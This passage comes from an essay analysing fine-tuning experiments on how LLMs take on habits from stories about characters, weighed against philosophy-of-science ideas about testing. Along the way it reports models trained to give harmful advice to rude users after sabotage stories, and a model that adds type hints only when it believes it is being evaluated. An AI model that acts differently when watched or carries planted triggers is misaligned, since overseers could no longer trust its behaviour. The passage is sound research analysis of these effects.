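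So the models learned both habits, and the active persona affects which one appears. This is close to the Dorvik experiment, except that a prompt for sarcasm replaces the second round of training. The stories link sarcasm to an animal, which is the held-out trait.

Another experiment changed the persona gradually. The rival character was helpful but sarcastic, put a numbered list in every reply, and ended every reply with a sentence in French. The researchers wrote prompts that added these features one at a time and explicitly ruled out the ones not yet added. As features accumulated, the ordinary helper's marker became rarer and the rival's mostly became more common. The rival's marker was already dominant after two features in every order the researchers used. In one order, those two features were French and lists, so the rival's marker dominated even while the assistant was still polite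 and not sarcastic.

The researchers also trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, directly on the stories, without presenting them as an assistant's replies. They used sample dialogues to make the model play either a helpful assistant or Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television. The helpful assistant favoured the helpful character's marker in all five pairings. Fred favoured the markers of the sarcastic and dismissive characters, but he favoured the helpful character's marker when the rival was a peer or a help-seeker.

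Neither persona had appeared in the stories, and the model had no established Assistant, so the transfer doesn't depend on post-training having first built a particular character. The transfer was substantially weaker, though, when the researchers mixed the stories with material like ordinary pretraining data. In other tests, simple triggered habits survived mixing with ordinary chat data, so a rule about a kind of character may be easier to lose in realistic training data than a simpler habit.

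### The university experiment

The most tightly controlled comparison used the names of universities. The researchers generated stories in which a helper owns a university-branded mug or sweatshirt, and filled in the university's name last. They chose the name from one of two lists, one including Harvard, MIT and Cambridge and the other including Wichita State and the University of Northern Iowa. When the other person in the story says they are confused, helpers with items from universities on one list start mentioning otters, while those with items from the other list start mentioning octopuses. The researchers again swapped the animals in a second dataset, which contains the same 7,216 stories and differs from the first only in the universities' names.

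GPT-4.1 showed the elite-university helpers' marker in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' marker in 21.7%. Nothing in the Assistant's training as a helpful chatbot obviously associates it with a university. The researchers suggest that the Assistant may resemble elite graduates incidentally, because it knows so much about technical subjects, or that representing it as an elite graduate improved its performance in post-training. They also note that ChatGPT often answers "MIT" when asked where it would have studied.

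The effect had the same direction for two other pairs of animals, but its size varied widely. Richer narration widened the gap for otters and octopuses from 22 to 28 points and shrank it for dolphins and elephants from 25 to 3. With Kimi-K2.6, the elite helpers led by 44.7% to 13.0% under one set of training settings. With a learning rate five times as high and larger batches, they led by only 26.5% to 23.3%, which the researchers do not count as a clear difference. The rival-pair experiments on the same model used these second settings and still produced large gaps, so a sweatshirt seems to be a much less reliable cue than a helpful manner.

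In a related experiment on beliefs, characters argued for giving priority either to future generations or to people alive today, and the researchers again varied only the characters' universities. GPT-4.1 favored future generations in 54.8% of its answers to open questions when the elite graduates argued for that side, 21.1% when they argued for people alive today, and 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities at random.

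In that experiment's second test, most of the shift came from training on the stories at all, regardless of who defended which view. Before training on the stories, the model chose a future-focused charity over the alternative 16.3% of the time. It did so 71.8% of the time after stories in which elite graduates defended the future, and 69.2% of the time after stories with randomly assigned universities.

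The result might also depend on how familiar the name is, rather than on whom the Assistant resembles. Models are trained on far more text about Harvard than about Wichita State, and may learn a new habit more easily when it is attached to a familiar name. Prompting the model to play a Wichita State graduate would test this. If the model switched to the other animal, as it did in the tests with sarcasm, resemblance would be the better explanation.

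### The case against surface copying

The simplest alternative to persona selection is that the models repeat patterns of words. If "crow" always follows "don't" in the training data, a model may reproduce the sequence in a chat without representing any character. The researchers accept that some copying probably occurs but argue that it can't explain their main results.

In the harmful-advice experiment, neither the insults nor the bad advice had fixed wording, and the test situations were new. In the spreadsheet experiment, no character stated a preference, so the model could not have been repeating one. With rival characters, the same trigger led to two different markers, and a model that merely continued word patterns would not be expected to favor the marker of the character it resembled. The Assistant also sometimes produced the marker when the prohibition came in the user's first message,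 although in the stories the prohibition came only after several turns.

These arguments are convincing against the copying of particular words, but less so against the matching of style. A helpful character's turn before the trigger tends to be long, polite and full of advice, like the Assistant's. The first-message test helps because the Assistant has not yet written anything whose style could match. However, marker rates were lower in that test, which suggests that earlier turns do contribute. The test was largely uninformative in the base model because average rates were below 10% for every pairing.

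### Three readings

If surface copying does not fully explain the transfer, at least three explanations remain, and *Story Imprinting* argues for the third. The division into three and most of the predictions that follow are this reference's own reconstruction.

On the first reading, fine-tuning selects an existing persona. The model has already learned many characters from pretraining, and the stories make it more likely that the Assistant is a particular one of them. In the earlier formula, w(h) × P(y | x, h), training changes the weights w(h) but not each character's behaviour, P(y | x, h).

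On the second account, fine-tuning changes the model's picture of what a kind of character is like. The Assistant is still a helpful character, but the model has learned that helpful characters talk about bees when someone tells them not to do something. Training changes P(y | x, h), the probability that a character of kind h behaves in a certain way, while the weights on the different kinds of character can stay the same.

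Latent-state matching explains transfer without treating characters as separate items. *Story Imprinting* defines L<sub>T</sub>(x) as the model's internal state just after a trigger T appears in a context x. Training teaches the model to produce a behaviour B when it is in state L<sub>T</sub>(story). In a later chat, the model produces B more often the more L<sub>T</sub>(test) resembles L<sub>T</sub>(story). Whether a character is helpful matters because it affects the state, but the topic, the layout of the text or anything else the model represents might affect it too.

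| Reading | What training changes | Distinctive prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection of an existing persona | Which character the Assistant is | The Assistant takes on a familiar character's other traits too, and a habit that no familiar character has does not transfer |
| Revision of a kind | What characters of that kind do | Every persona of that kind gets the habit, including personas prompted later, and other personas do not |
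| Latent-state matching | What follows a certain internal state | Transfer rises with any internal resemblance, including resemblance that has nothing to do with character |

The bees are a serious problem for the first reading because, before training, the model is unlikely to have known a type of person who is helpful until someone forbids something and then can't stop talking about bees. The training examples also give the model little reason to change how much weight it gives to different personas. Every example shows the Assistant fulfilling a request for a story, which a kind assistant and a sarcastic one would both do. And one dataset contains both types of character, so even if writing such stories implied something about the Assistant, that wouldn't explain why one type has more influence.

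The second reading explains the results much better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant is a helpful character in 95% of conversations and a dismissive one in 5%, and that after training the helpful character mentions bees half the time and the dismissive one mentions crows half the time. Then bees appear in 47.5% of conversations and crows in 2.5%. If a system prompt makes the persona dismissive 90% of the time, bees fall to 5% and crows rise to 45%. Revision produces both the affinity effect and its reversal. It also explains how Fred could acquire a habit even though he didn't exist during training.

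The observed rates are harder to explain by persona selection. The dismissive characters' marker appeared in about 10% of conversations without any special prompt. For persona selection to produce that rate, the Assistant would have to be dismissive in at least a tenth of its conversations, even if dismissive characters always used the marker. The help-seekers' marker appeared in about 20%, but the Assistant can hardly have been seeking help in a fifth of conversations where the user came to it for advice.

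Some of the habit must therefore transfer from one kind of character to another. The second reading can account for this if the kinds overlap, so that a story about a help-seeker also changes the model's picture of polite people in general. But then the degree of overlap explains the result, which makes the second reading very similar to the third.

Latent-state matching directly predicts this partial transfer. It also fits the experiment with French and numbered lists, which are more about format than personality. That evidence is suggestive at best, since people recognise one another by verbal habits, and a sentence of French at the end of every message might well identify a character.

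In a preliminary result, transfer to the Assistant was not significantly greater when the researchers wrote stories about AI characters instead of humans. One might have expected a clear difference on the persona account, since Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI and so draws on what it has read about how AIs behave. But they also think the Assistant draws on human characters, so the result doesn't refute them. Latent-state matching didn't predict the result either. The researchers concluded that whether a character is an AI matters less to the similarity relevant to transfer than they might have supposed.

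### A defender's reply

*Story Imprinting* gives two reasons why its results complicate the persona selection model. The training stories are third-person accounts of other people, so they provide no direct evidence about what kind of persona the Assistant is. The habits are also arbitrary, so they are unlikely to belong to any coherent persona from pretraining.

A defender can answer the first objection by pointing out that Marks and colleagues explicitly count descriptive documents as evidence about the Assistant, as well as examples of its own behaviour. Besides Pangolin, they cite a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained Llama Nemotron on documents saying that it adds type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program uses) to Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when someone told it that it was being evaluated, or when it could infer this. Marks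 and colleagues also recommend training on stories about admirable AIs, as role models.

The answer to the second reason is that post-training refines a persona, so it doesn't have to pick a ready-made one. Marks and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools. No character from pretraining knows this syntax, so the model learns in post-training that the Assistant knows it. A defender could say that the model learns about the bees in much the same way.

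Both answers require an extra assumption. The Nemotron documents were about Nemotron, whereas the stories are about Mai and Reese, whose only connection to the Assistant is that they help others. To count the stories as evidence about the Assistant, we have to assume that whatever is true of helpful people is probably true of it too. A predictive model could reasonably infer this, and that inference amounts to the second reading.

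The comparison with tool syntax is weaker because the syntax is a skill, and the training examples show the Assistant using it. Bringing up bees is a disposition, and no example shows the Assistant doing it in conversation. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the summary for general readers, says that refinements stay "roughly within the space of existing personas". It is hard to think of a habit that would fall outside that space if it includes a helper that suddenly fixates on bees.

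### Whether the account remains testable

The definition of persona selection used here covers changes in "which version" of a persona the model enacts. Interpreted broadly, it includes the second reading, since an Assistant that talks about bees is a new version of the Assistant. But it would then also include almost any lasting change in the Assistant's behaviour. If the stories had had no effect, a defender of persona selection could have said that stories about unrelated characters are no evidence about the Assistant. Because the account can accommodate either outcome, the observed effect does little to support it.

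A critic made the same complaint in the online discussion of the post by Marks and colleagues. The critic noted that well-meaning programmers also write insecure code, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance. Marks disagreed, estimating that about a sixth of the examples set file permissions to let anyone do anything without being asked to, which he thought looked less like honest error than the critic had assumed. He also argued that the test is whether malicious behaviour becomes more common than in the original model, even if it stays rare. The critic conceded that the opposite of the result with archaic bird names would be harder to explain.

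This complaint applies more strongly to the reply to *Story Imprinting* than to the bird-name case. Few people would have predicted that old bird names would make a model sound more modern, but with third-person stories, either transfer or no transfer would have seemed natural.

The account becomes testable again if its defenders say beforehand whose behaviour counts as evidence about the Assistant and which other traits should follow. Another participant in the discussion proposed an experiment that would require this. Some documents describe an AI assistant called John who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach, and others describe one called Sam who also likes the beach, but prefers basketball and Dutch art. Experimenters then train the model to like the beach and check whether it favours football or basketball, varying how many documents describe each assistant. If the model had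 only learned that assistants have hobbies, its answer should not change with that ratio. *Story Imprinting* does not include such a test.

Predictions should also include the direction and size of the effect. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* explains transfer by distinguishing a default persona shared across contexts from local personas tied to particular ones. Across 120 fine-tuned models, the more the training context's persona resembled the default persona, the more narrowly behaviour generalised, with a correlation of 0.72 for one Qwen model. This seems to be the opposite of the affinity effect, in which resemblance increased transfer. The two findings may well be compatible, since one concerns how far a behaviour spreads beyond its training context and the other concerns which of two characters influences the Assistant. But a persona theorist could explain either finding after the fact,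 which is a good reason to ask for the direction in advance.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) report a regularity in the size of transfer that any account should explain. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, they compared how often models showed a persona in the domain of their fine-tuning with how often they showed it elsewhere. On a probit scale, which converts percentages into positions on a bell curve, the two rates fall roughly on a straight line, and the same line fits Qwen and Llama models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moves a model along this line.

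Fine-tuning only the later layers, however, gives a shallower line for unsafe behaviour, meaning that the model still learns the behaviour well in the training domain but shows less of it elsewhere. The weights in the persona formula depend on the training examples, and the formula has no term for which layers are trained. A defender of persona selection would have to add one, perhaps by arguing that the earlier layers represent the character and the later ones its particular actions.

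Latent-state matching has a similar weakness, because *Story Imprinting* doesn't specify how to compute the similarity between two states. If researchers infer similarity from how much a habit transfers, they can't use that similarity to explain the transfer. The experiment with French and lists partly avoids this circularity, because the researchers chose which features to add before they measured anything. A stricter test would compare the model's internal states before any fine-tuning to predict which characters will have the most influence.

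The placeholder method from the university experiment could also help separate the second reading from the third. Suppose the characters in all the stories are equally helpful, and the researchers fill in only the weather. When someone forbids something, the helper talks about bees on a rainy day and crows on a sunny day. A user then tells the Assistant that it is raining and asks it not to suggest a museum. If bees appear about as readily as they did with helpful characters, the model would seem to be matching situations in general. If the weather has little effect while a change of manner still has a large one, characters have a special role in how these habits spread.

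## When a successful prediction was built into the experiment

Suppose the Dorvik model recommends trains, as the experimenters predicted. A sceptic may be unimpressed. The experimenters wrote thousands of documents in which the same assistant rhymes and prefers trains, so it is hardly surprising that a model trained on them does both. If the sceptic is right, the success is a confirmation by construction, meaning that the design made it likely whether or not the hypothesis under test is true. The argument goes like this:

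1. The experimenters wrote the two traits together.
2. Any learner that tracks what occurs together in its training data will reproduce the traits together.
3. So the model would probably have recommended trains even without persona selection.

### Whether the argument works

The experimenters paired the traits, but they can vary how closely the documents link them. A forum post in which Dorvik answers a tax question in couplets and then suggests taking the train to the tax office puts verse and trains in the same document. The experimenters could instead write some documents that mention only the verse and others that mention only the trains, with nothing in common but Dorvik's name. They could also describe the verse without quoting any. Dorvik would have the same traits, but the model would have fewer ways to associate verse with trains without him.

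The claim about learners is too strong. After training on repeated copies of one sentence about a chatbot's task, the models in the Pangolin experiment almost never did the task, and the charter documents had only a modest effect on how well one model followed the held-out clauses. Models learn only some co-occurrences, and what they learn from documents may not show up in chat.

So success isn't guaranteed without persona selection, but the sceptic's objection doesn't need it to be. A model might learn that verse and trains go together in text, no matter who is speaking, which we can call plain association. The objection succeeds if plain association makes the result nearly as likely as persona selection does, because the likelihood ratio is then close to 1. That seems quite plausible if couplets and timetables appear together in thousands of documents.

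### Building the ground truth and building the outcome

Researchers can reasonably plant the answer to a question if doing so doesn't determine whether the test will find it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method for discovering how a model's behaviour has changed. To check the method, the researchers gave a model a known trait by prompting it to answer like a certain kind of person, then looked at whether the method identified that trait. They needed the planted trait to have a correct answer to compare with the method's output, and the method could still have missed it.

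Dorvik's list of traits is a ground truth of this kind. The outcome is what the model recommends in chat after further training on verse alone. If the documents include sample chats in which rhymed answers recommend trains, the experimenters have built in the outcome as well, because the test then repeats the training. To check whether they built in only the traits or also the outcome, one can ask whether the prediction would probably have failed if the same traits had been planted but persona selection were false.

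### Less obvious ways to build in the outcome

The language model that writes the documents may add traits of its own. Asked for a newspaper feature about an assistant that rhymes and loves trains, it may make Dorvik nostalgic and unhurried. Training on verse could then make the Assistant nostalgic, and a nostalgic assistant might recommend trains even if no document had mentioned them. To avoid this kind of problem, the university experiment in *Story Imprinting* filled in the university's name last, since a generator would probably give MIT graduates high incomes and homes in Boston. *Story Imprinting* notes that this method works only for differences that come down to a few substitutions, which rules out dispositions such as sarcasm. It would work for Dorvik's taste in transport, since the generator could write about "the [vehicle] from the [terminal]" and the experimenters could choose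 trains or planes afterwards.

Standard advice on inventing characters makes this problem worse. *FURINA* (2025), a role-playing benchmark, calls for synthetic characters with memories, relationships and a coherent worldview. Such characters are sensible for testing whether a model can stay in character, but their traits tend to explain one another, so a model might predict one trait from another without ever having read about the character.

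Test questions can also overlap with the training data. If a training document shows Dorvik advising someone on how to get from Lyon to Hamburg, a question about that journey mostly tests memory. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) guards against this by using one set of questions to extract a trait from a model's internal activity and a separate set to evaluate the result. *Story Imprinting* based its stories about harmful advice on 140 everyday situations and tested the models on twelve others.

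Test questions can share a pattern with the training questions even when every one of them is new. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a chat model on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. On unrelated questions from the same collection, the share of answers that the researchers judged truthful rose from 32% to 58%, which they took as evidence that the model had a truthful persona. They also pointed out that a model could improve its score just by answering "no" more often, because many of the questions rest on a false assumption. On questions from a different collection, the truthful share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a larger effect on that collection, lowering the truthful share to 31%.

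Experimenters may keep adding training documents until the effect appears. If 5,000 documents don't produce a shift towards trains, they can try 50,000, and at some point plain association may be enough to produce one. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo describes a statistical version of this problem in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (2014). Someone who keeps collecting data until a confidence interval excludes zero will very probably get such an interval eventually, even if the true value is zero. In language models, the settings can matter as much as the amount of data. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that repeated supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data mostly left traits unchanged or weakened them, and that the rare cases of amplification depended on narrow combinations of settings.

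It helps to report the results for every dose. *Story Imprinting* does this for datasets of 6,000 stories containing 0, 100 and 2,000 sabotage stories. The model gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users when there were no sabotage stories, in 16% when there were 100, and in an even higher share when there were 2,000.

Success is also too easy if any set of traits counts as a persona. *A Case for Model Persona Research* defines latent personas loosely as "collections of correlated propensities". By that definition, a model that mentions trains whenever it writes verse has a persona, so plain association counts as persona selection and can't be a rival explanation. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2026), in *Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, ask whether any mathematical definition of personas yields precise, testable predictions. In the discussion below their post, one proposed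 definition counted a Wikipedia article as a persona, and a later version restricted the term to sources that are agentic or humanlike. The restriction is necessary here because the experiment can test persona selection only if a model could also link two traits in some other way.

### Evidence used to build a hypothesis

Philosophers of science have long debated a related problem, in which someone uses evidence to construct a hypothesis and then cites the same evidence to support it. Evidence is use-novel if it played no part in constructing the hypothesis. *Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) gives the example of a creationist who says that God made the world in 4004 BC and put fossil-like patterns in the rocks. This version of creationism fits the fossil record, but only because the creationist took the details from the fossils.

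Worrall accepts some evidence of this kind. A physicist who already accepts that light is a wave can shine sodium light through two slits, measure the spacing of the bright bands and calculate the wavelength. If light is a wave, the measurement is an excellent reason to accept that wavelength, but it gives no reason to think that light is a wave. Similarly, a creationist can use the fossils to choose a version of creationism, but they give no one a reason to be a creationist. The wave theory itself gains support when physicists use the calculated wavelength to predict something else correctly, such as the pattern behind a single slit.

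Worrall holds that a known fact can also support a theory if it follows from the theory without special adjustments. For example, Mars sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to add an extra circle to the planet's orbit to explain this, but in Copernicus's system it follows from the Earth overtaking Mars.

This distinction exposes a weakness in some explanations of emergent misalignment. If a theorist concludes that insecure code suggests a malicious character because the model trained on it behaved maliciously, that behaviour supports the conclusion only for people who already accept the persona account.

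Alan Musgrave, whose objection Worrall discusses, argued that the use-novelty requirement makes support depend on biography, since two scientists could reach the same theory by different routes and only one of them might have used the evidence. Worrall replies that support depends on whether the general theory itself gives a reason for the detail, regardless of what any particular scientist noticed. Colin Howson pointed to ordinary statistics, where a sample of balls from an urn both suggests an estimate of the proportion of white balls and supports it. Worrall accepts this, but says that the support is conditional on assumptions about the urn that the sample did not test. Steele and Werndl, in *Model-Selection Theory*, use a case from climate science to argue that the usual intuitions about use-novelty and double-counting are too crude.

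The Dorvik experiment easily satisfies the requirement, because the persona account existed before the experiment and nobody used the model's travel advice to construct it. Rhyme training even plays a similar role to the two-slit measurement, since it fixes which character the Assistant resembles, and the preference for trains is then a separate prediction. The sceptic's complaint still applies because the experimenters designed the training data to fit the hypothesis. They decided how rhyme and trains are related in Dorvik, whereas experimenters don't decide how the two-slit and single-slit patterns are related.

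### Severe tests

Mayo's requirement deals with the complaint more directly. She argues that data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if they fit it and would be unlikely to fit so well if it were false. She calls a test that meets both conditions severe. When someone dented her 1976 Camaro, she searched near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and police then had the driver back it into hers. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. She had used the dent both to find the suspect and as evidence against him, but an innocent driver's car would have been very unlikely to match so well.

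On this view, evidence can be use-novel and still be weak. The simplest Dorvik experiment is an example, because its prediction may well come true even if persona selection is false. Staley (1996) makes a similar argument about the search for the top quark. Staley thinks a principle that physicists invoked there, which looked like use-novelty, makes more sense as a demand for severe tests.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober objected that Mayo's requirement would rule out reliable measurement. Whatever an object weighs, a hypothesis based on a good scale's reading will fit that reading, so a fit seems certain even if the hypothesis is false. Mayo replied that this confuses two probabilities. The scale is certain to give some reading, but it is very unlikely to read three ounces if the object doesn't weigh about three ounces.

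Her reply also clarifies what experimenters may plant. Each team will predict whichever preference it plants, whether for trains or planes, so its prediction is certain to match its documents. This is a problem only if the prediction would also tend to come true without persona selection.

Worrall complains instead that Mayo counts some procedures as tests even though their results can't go against the hypothesis. For example, calculating a class's average exam score from the individual scores demonstrates the average but doesn't test it. This objection matters less for Dorvik, since the model can always recommend the plane, which would count against the hypothesis.

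Mayo (2025) also discusses critics who think that severity should play no part in inference. They appeal to the Likelihood Principle, according to which data bear on hypotheses only through how probable each hypothesis makes the data actually observed. In the basic Dorvik experiment, the two approaches lead to largely the same conclusion. If success has a probability of 0.8 under plain association, the test isn't severe, and the likelihood ratio can't be more than 1.25. The approaches differ when experimenters keep raising the dose, because Mayo's approach takes the stopping rule into account and the Likelihood Principle doesn't. But leaving out the doses that failed is a mistake under either approach, because they are also data.

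### How much a control can add

A good control can make success much less likely if only plain association is involved. For example, experimenters can keep the same sentences but spread them over several characters, so that no character has both traits. They then count a success only if the original documents shift the model towards trains clearly more than the control documents do.

Suppose persona selection and plain association are the only possible explanations and are equally likely at the start. The probabilities of success in this table are invented for illustration.

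| Design | Success if persona selection | Success if plain association | Persona selection after a success | Persona selection after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dorvik documents only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| With scattered traits as a control | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With the simple design, success has a probability of 0.9 under persona selection and 0.8 under plain association, so it raises the probability of persona selection from 0.50 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53. The control also requires a clear difference between two models. This lowers the probability of success slightly under persona selection, from 0.9 to 0.8, but much more under plain association, from 0.8 to 0.2. Success with the control therefore raises the probability of persona selection from 0.50 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 0.80.

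Twelve independent successes with the simple design would provide as much evidence as one success with the control. Repeated successes wouldn't be independent, though, because the same flaw would affect every repetition, so twelve would provide less. A failure with the simple design is stronger evidence against persona selection than a success is for it, because a failure is twice as likely under plain association as under persona selection, while a success is only 1.125 times as likely under persona selection.

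How strongly a successful prediction supports persona selection depends on how well the control works. If success still had a probability of 0.5 under plain association, observing it would raise the probability of persona selection only to about 0.62.

### Scattering the traits

Joshi and colleagues ran a control of this kind on a very small scale. They trained four-layer networks from scratch on equations, each labelled with the agent that supposedly produced it. Every operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one as the true meaning. In one version of the data, two of the four agents used the true meaning of every operator 80% to 100% of the time, and the other two used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no agent was truthful in general.

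The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal state as input, to predict whether the network would complete an equation truthfully. They tested the probe on operators absent from its training data, and it did better when truthfulness was concentrated in the same agents. In another test, they added new agents whose equations covered only some of the operators. If the original data contained generally truthful agents, the networks gave true answers a higher probability the more truthful the new agent was. Without generally truthful agents in the original data, the results varied widely.

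Both versions had four agents and the same number of equations, so the difference in results seems to come from how truthfulness was distributed. But the control may also have changed the overall share of true equations. If no two agents were truthful about the same operator, at most one agent in four usually gave the true answer for any operator, compared with two in four in the other version.

Experimenters can match the Dorvik documents more closely by using the same documents in the main and scattered versions and changing only the assistants' names. They start with 20,000 documents that show an assistant writing verse and 20,000 that show one preferring trains. No document shows both traits, and each has a blank wherever the assistant's name belongs. They then fill the blanks with eight names, including Dorvik. In the main version, each name gets 2,500 documents of each kind, so all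 eight assistants have both traits. In the scattered version, four names get 5,000 verse documents each and the other four get 5,000 train documents each. Every assistant therefore has 5,000 documents in each version.

If the model has only learned that verse and trains both appear in these documents, the two versions should have about the same effect. Persona selection predicts a larger shift from the main version, in which rhyming assistants like trains. It may also predict a small shift from the scattered version, because a model that comes to treat the Assistant as one of the eight might give it some of the others' habits.

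### A better Dorvik experiment

The experimenters can choose the traits at random from a long list of unrelated habits, such as preferring trains, recommending pears and giving distances in nautical miles. This keeps their own sense of which traits belong together from influencing the choice.

Experimenters should train a trait that ordinary assistants almost never show. Plain rhyme isn't ideal because, with the invented weights used earlier, an ordinary assistant that likes verse kept about a third of the total weight however many rhymed examples the model was trained on. If Dorvik instead ended every rhymed answer with the name of a colour, and an ordinary verse-lover did this one time in a hundred, a single example would give assistants like Dorvik more than 99% of the weight. The persona account would then have to predict that trains will appear, and a defender could no longer explain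 their absence by saying that the Assistant just likes verse.

Next, the experimenters make a second copy of each version, changed so that the assistants prefer planes. This change serves the same purpose as swapping the animals in the story experiments. All four models get the same training on verse, and the main rival explanations predict different results.

| Documents | Persona selection | Plain association | Existing link between verse and trains |
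| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same assistants rhyme and prefer trains | Towards trains | Towards trains | Towards trains |
| Same assistants rhyme and prefer planes | Towards planes | Towards planes | Towards trains |
| Some assistants rhyme, others prefer trains | Little or no shift | Towards trains | Towards trains |
| Some assistants rhyme, others prefer planes | Little or no shift | Towards planes | Towards trains |

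All four models have to receive the same dose, including the same number of rhymed examples, learning rate and length of training. The experimenters should also fix the dose in advance. If they want to study its effect, they can choose several levels beforehand and publish the results for all of them.

Experimenters should also choose the held-out traits, the questions and the scoring rule before training. Rubin (2025) lists data dredging and selective reporting among the practices that can make a false hypothesis more likely to pass a test. If experimenters plant ten held-out traits and each has a 5% chance of shifting by accident, the chance that at least one will shift is 40%. Anyone who chooses which trait to report after seeing the results can present that accident as a successful prediction.

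The questions should not themselves call for the trait. Mukherjee and colleagues used such questions, which they call persona-independent, and had a judge model classify the replies as consistent with the persona, inconsistent with it, or degenerate, meaning incoherent or repetitive. The degenerate category is worth copying because without it, a damaged model might appear to have lost or gained a preference.

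The experimenters also need to say what would count as a failure. They could train each of the four models five times and require that, for both trains and planes, the main version shifts travel advice on average at least ten percentage points further in the planted direction than the scattered version does. A smaller difference in either case would be a failure, provided an earlier check had shown that the models learned the characters. Defenders of persona selection should agree to this rule beforehand.

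| Control | Rival explanation it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| Traits chosen by lot, with names and vehicles filled in last | The traits were already connected, or the generator connected them |
| Swapped preferences | Training on verse or on the documents favours trains in general |
| Scattered traits | Plain association |
| Matched dose, fixed in advance | One model had more training, or the experimenters searched for a setting that worked |
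| Test questions unlike the documents | The model repeats remembered answers |
| Traits and failure rule fixed in advance | The experimenters selected an accidental shift |

The travel agent test proposed earlier is still useful, because none of these controls shows whether the shift is specific to the Assistant.

### The rival that survives

Latent-state matching can explain a success even with all these controls. When the model learns about Dorvik's taste for trains, its internal state presumably reflects which assistant the document is about. Rhyming in a later chat may put the model in a similar state, and it would then recommend trains. In the scattered version, the model never learned about trains in a state connected with a rhyming assistant. Latent-state matching therefore predicts the same results as persona selection for all four models.

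If we add latent-state matching as a third hypothesis, and give it the same starting probability as the other two and the same 0.8 chance of success as persona selection, a successful prediction leaves persona selection and latent-state matching at about 0.44 each and plain association at 0.11. Mayo makes a similar point about the 1919 eclipse, when the observed bending of starlight could be closer to Einstein's prediction than to Newton's without ruling out every other way general relativity could be false. Work by Joshi and colleagues makes latent-state matching harder to dismiss. They trained networks only on equations, and the networks still generalised according to which agent an equation came from, so a model can evidently group behaviours by source without representing anything like a person.

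Experimenters could adapt the weather test suggested for the story experiments. They would keep the rhyming assistants separate from those that prefer trains but set the documents in named towns, with one assistant of each kind in every town. In a comparison version, the two kinds would work in different towns. If sharing a town connects verse to trains about as strongly as sharing an assistant did, characters have no special role in the transfer. A much weaker connection would favour persona selection, but a defender of latent-state matching could reply that models represent who is speaking more strongly than where the speaker works. Testing that reply would require the comparison of internal states proposed earlier.

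## What the comparison with model organisms supports

AI researchers often train a model to have some property, such as a hidden goal or a false belief, so that they can study it in a case where they know it is present. They call the result a model organism, and models with planted characters are one example. The term comes from biology, where it means a species, such as the rat, that scientists study partly to learn about others. Medical researchers have learned a great deal from rats, but this supports the ordinary-case claim only if the reasons for trusting inferences from rats to people also apply to inferences from the Dorvik model to a model fine-tuned on insecure code.

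### From rats to people

Biologists have three main reasons to expect that a result in rats will hold in people. Rats and humans share ancestors, so they probably share much of their physiology. Researchers can sometimes show that the mechanism they are studying works the same way in both. And they can check some results directly in humans, through clinical trials, population studies or experiments on human cells.

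The philosophers LaFollette and Shanks think that biologists rely too heavily on shared ancestry. They distinguish two uses of animal models. A hypothetical analogical model suggests ideas about humans, which researchers then test by other means. A causal analogue model serves as evidence about what causes what in humans. An animal can suggest good ideas if its organs do roughly the same jobs as ours, but it can support causal conclusions only if it also has no causally relevant differences from humans.

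The main example is phenol, which pigs, rats and humans all make easier to excrete by attaching another molecule to it. Humans process about 80% of it with sulphate and 12% with glucuronic acid. In rats the split is 45% to 40%, and pigs use glucuronic acid for about 95%. A scientist who had studied only pigs might therefore make a reasonable but wrong guess about humans. Even rats and mice, which are closely related, give the same result for only 70% of the substances that researchers have tested for causing cancer.

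The known human carcinogens also cause cancer in rats at high doses, but this doesn't show that animal tests can tell which substances are dangerous to humans. LaFollette and Shanks point out that in one set of tests, 19 out of 20 substances that probably don't cause cancer in humans also caused it in rats. A test that is positive for nearly every substance will catch nearly every carcinogen, but a positive result is weak evidence that a substance causes cancer in humans.

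Planted characters may have the same weakness. Suppose that safety behaviour disappears after benign fine-tuning for some reason unrelated to personas. Experimenters could still plant an assistant character who is brisk and careless about safety, train the model to be brisk, and see the carelessness appear. They could probably imitate most side effects this way, whatever the real cause, so a successful imitation is weak evidence that the original side effect came from a persona.

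### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers who study a process in rats can't know that rats and humans have no relevant differences unless they already know how the process works in humans, in which case they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott reviews the book with research on language models in mind.

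Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, which *Models and mechanisms* also proposes for animal research. Researchers break the process into stages and compare the animal with humans only at the stages where differences are most likely to matter. A late stage can be particularly informative because earlier differences would often show up there too.

For example, aflatoxins, a group of toxic compounds, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. Feeding aflatoxins to people to find out which animal humans resemble would be unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process them. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the compounds very effectively, while rats and humans did not. A mutation that appeared in living rats also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers could therefore establish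 that the rat was the better model without first knowing that aflatoxins cause cancer in people.

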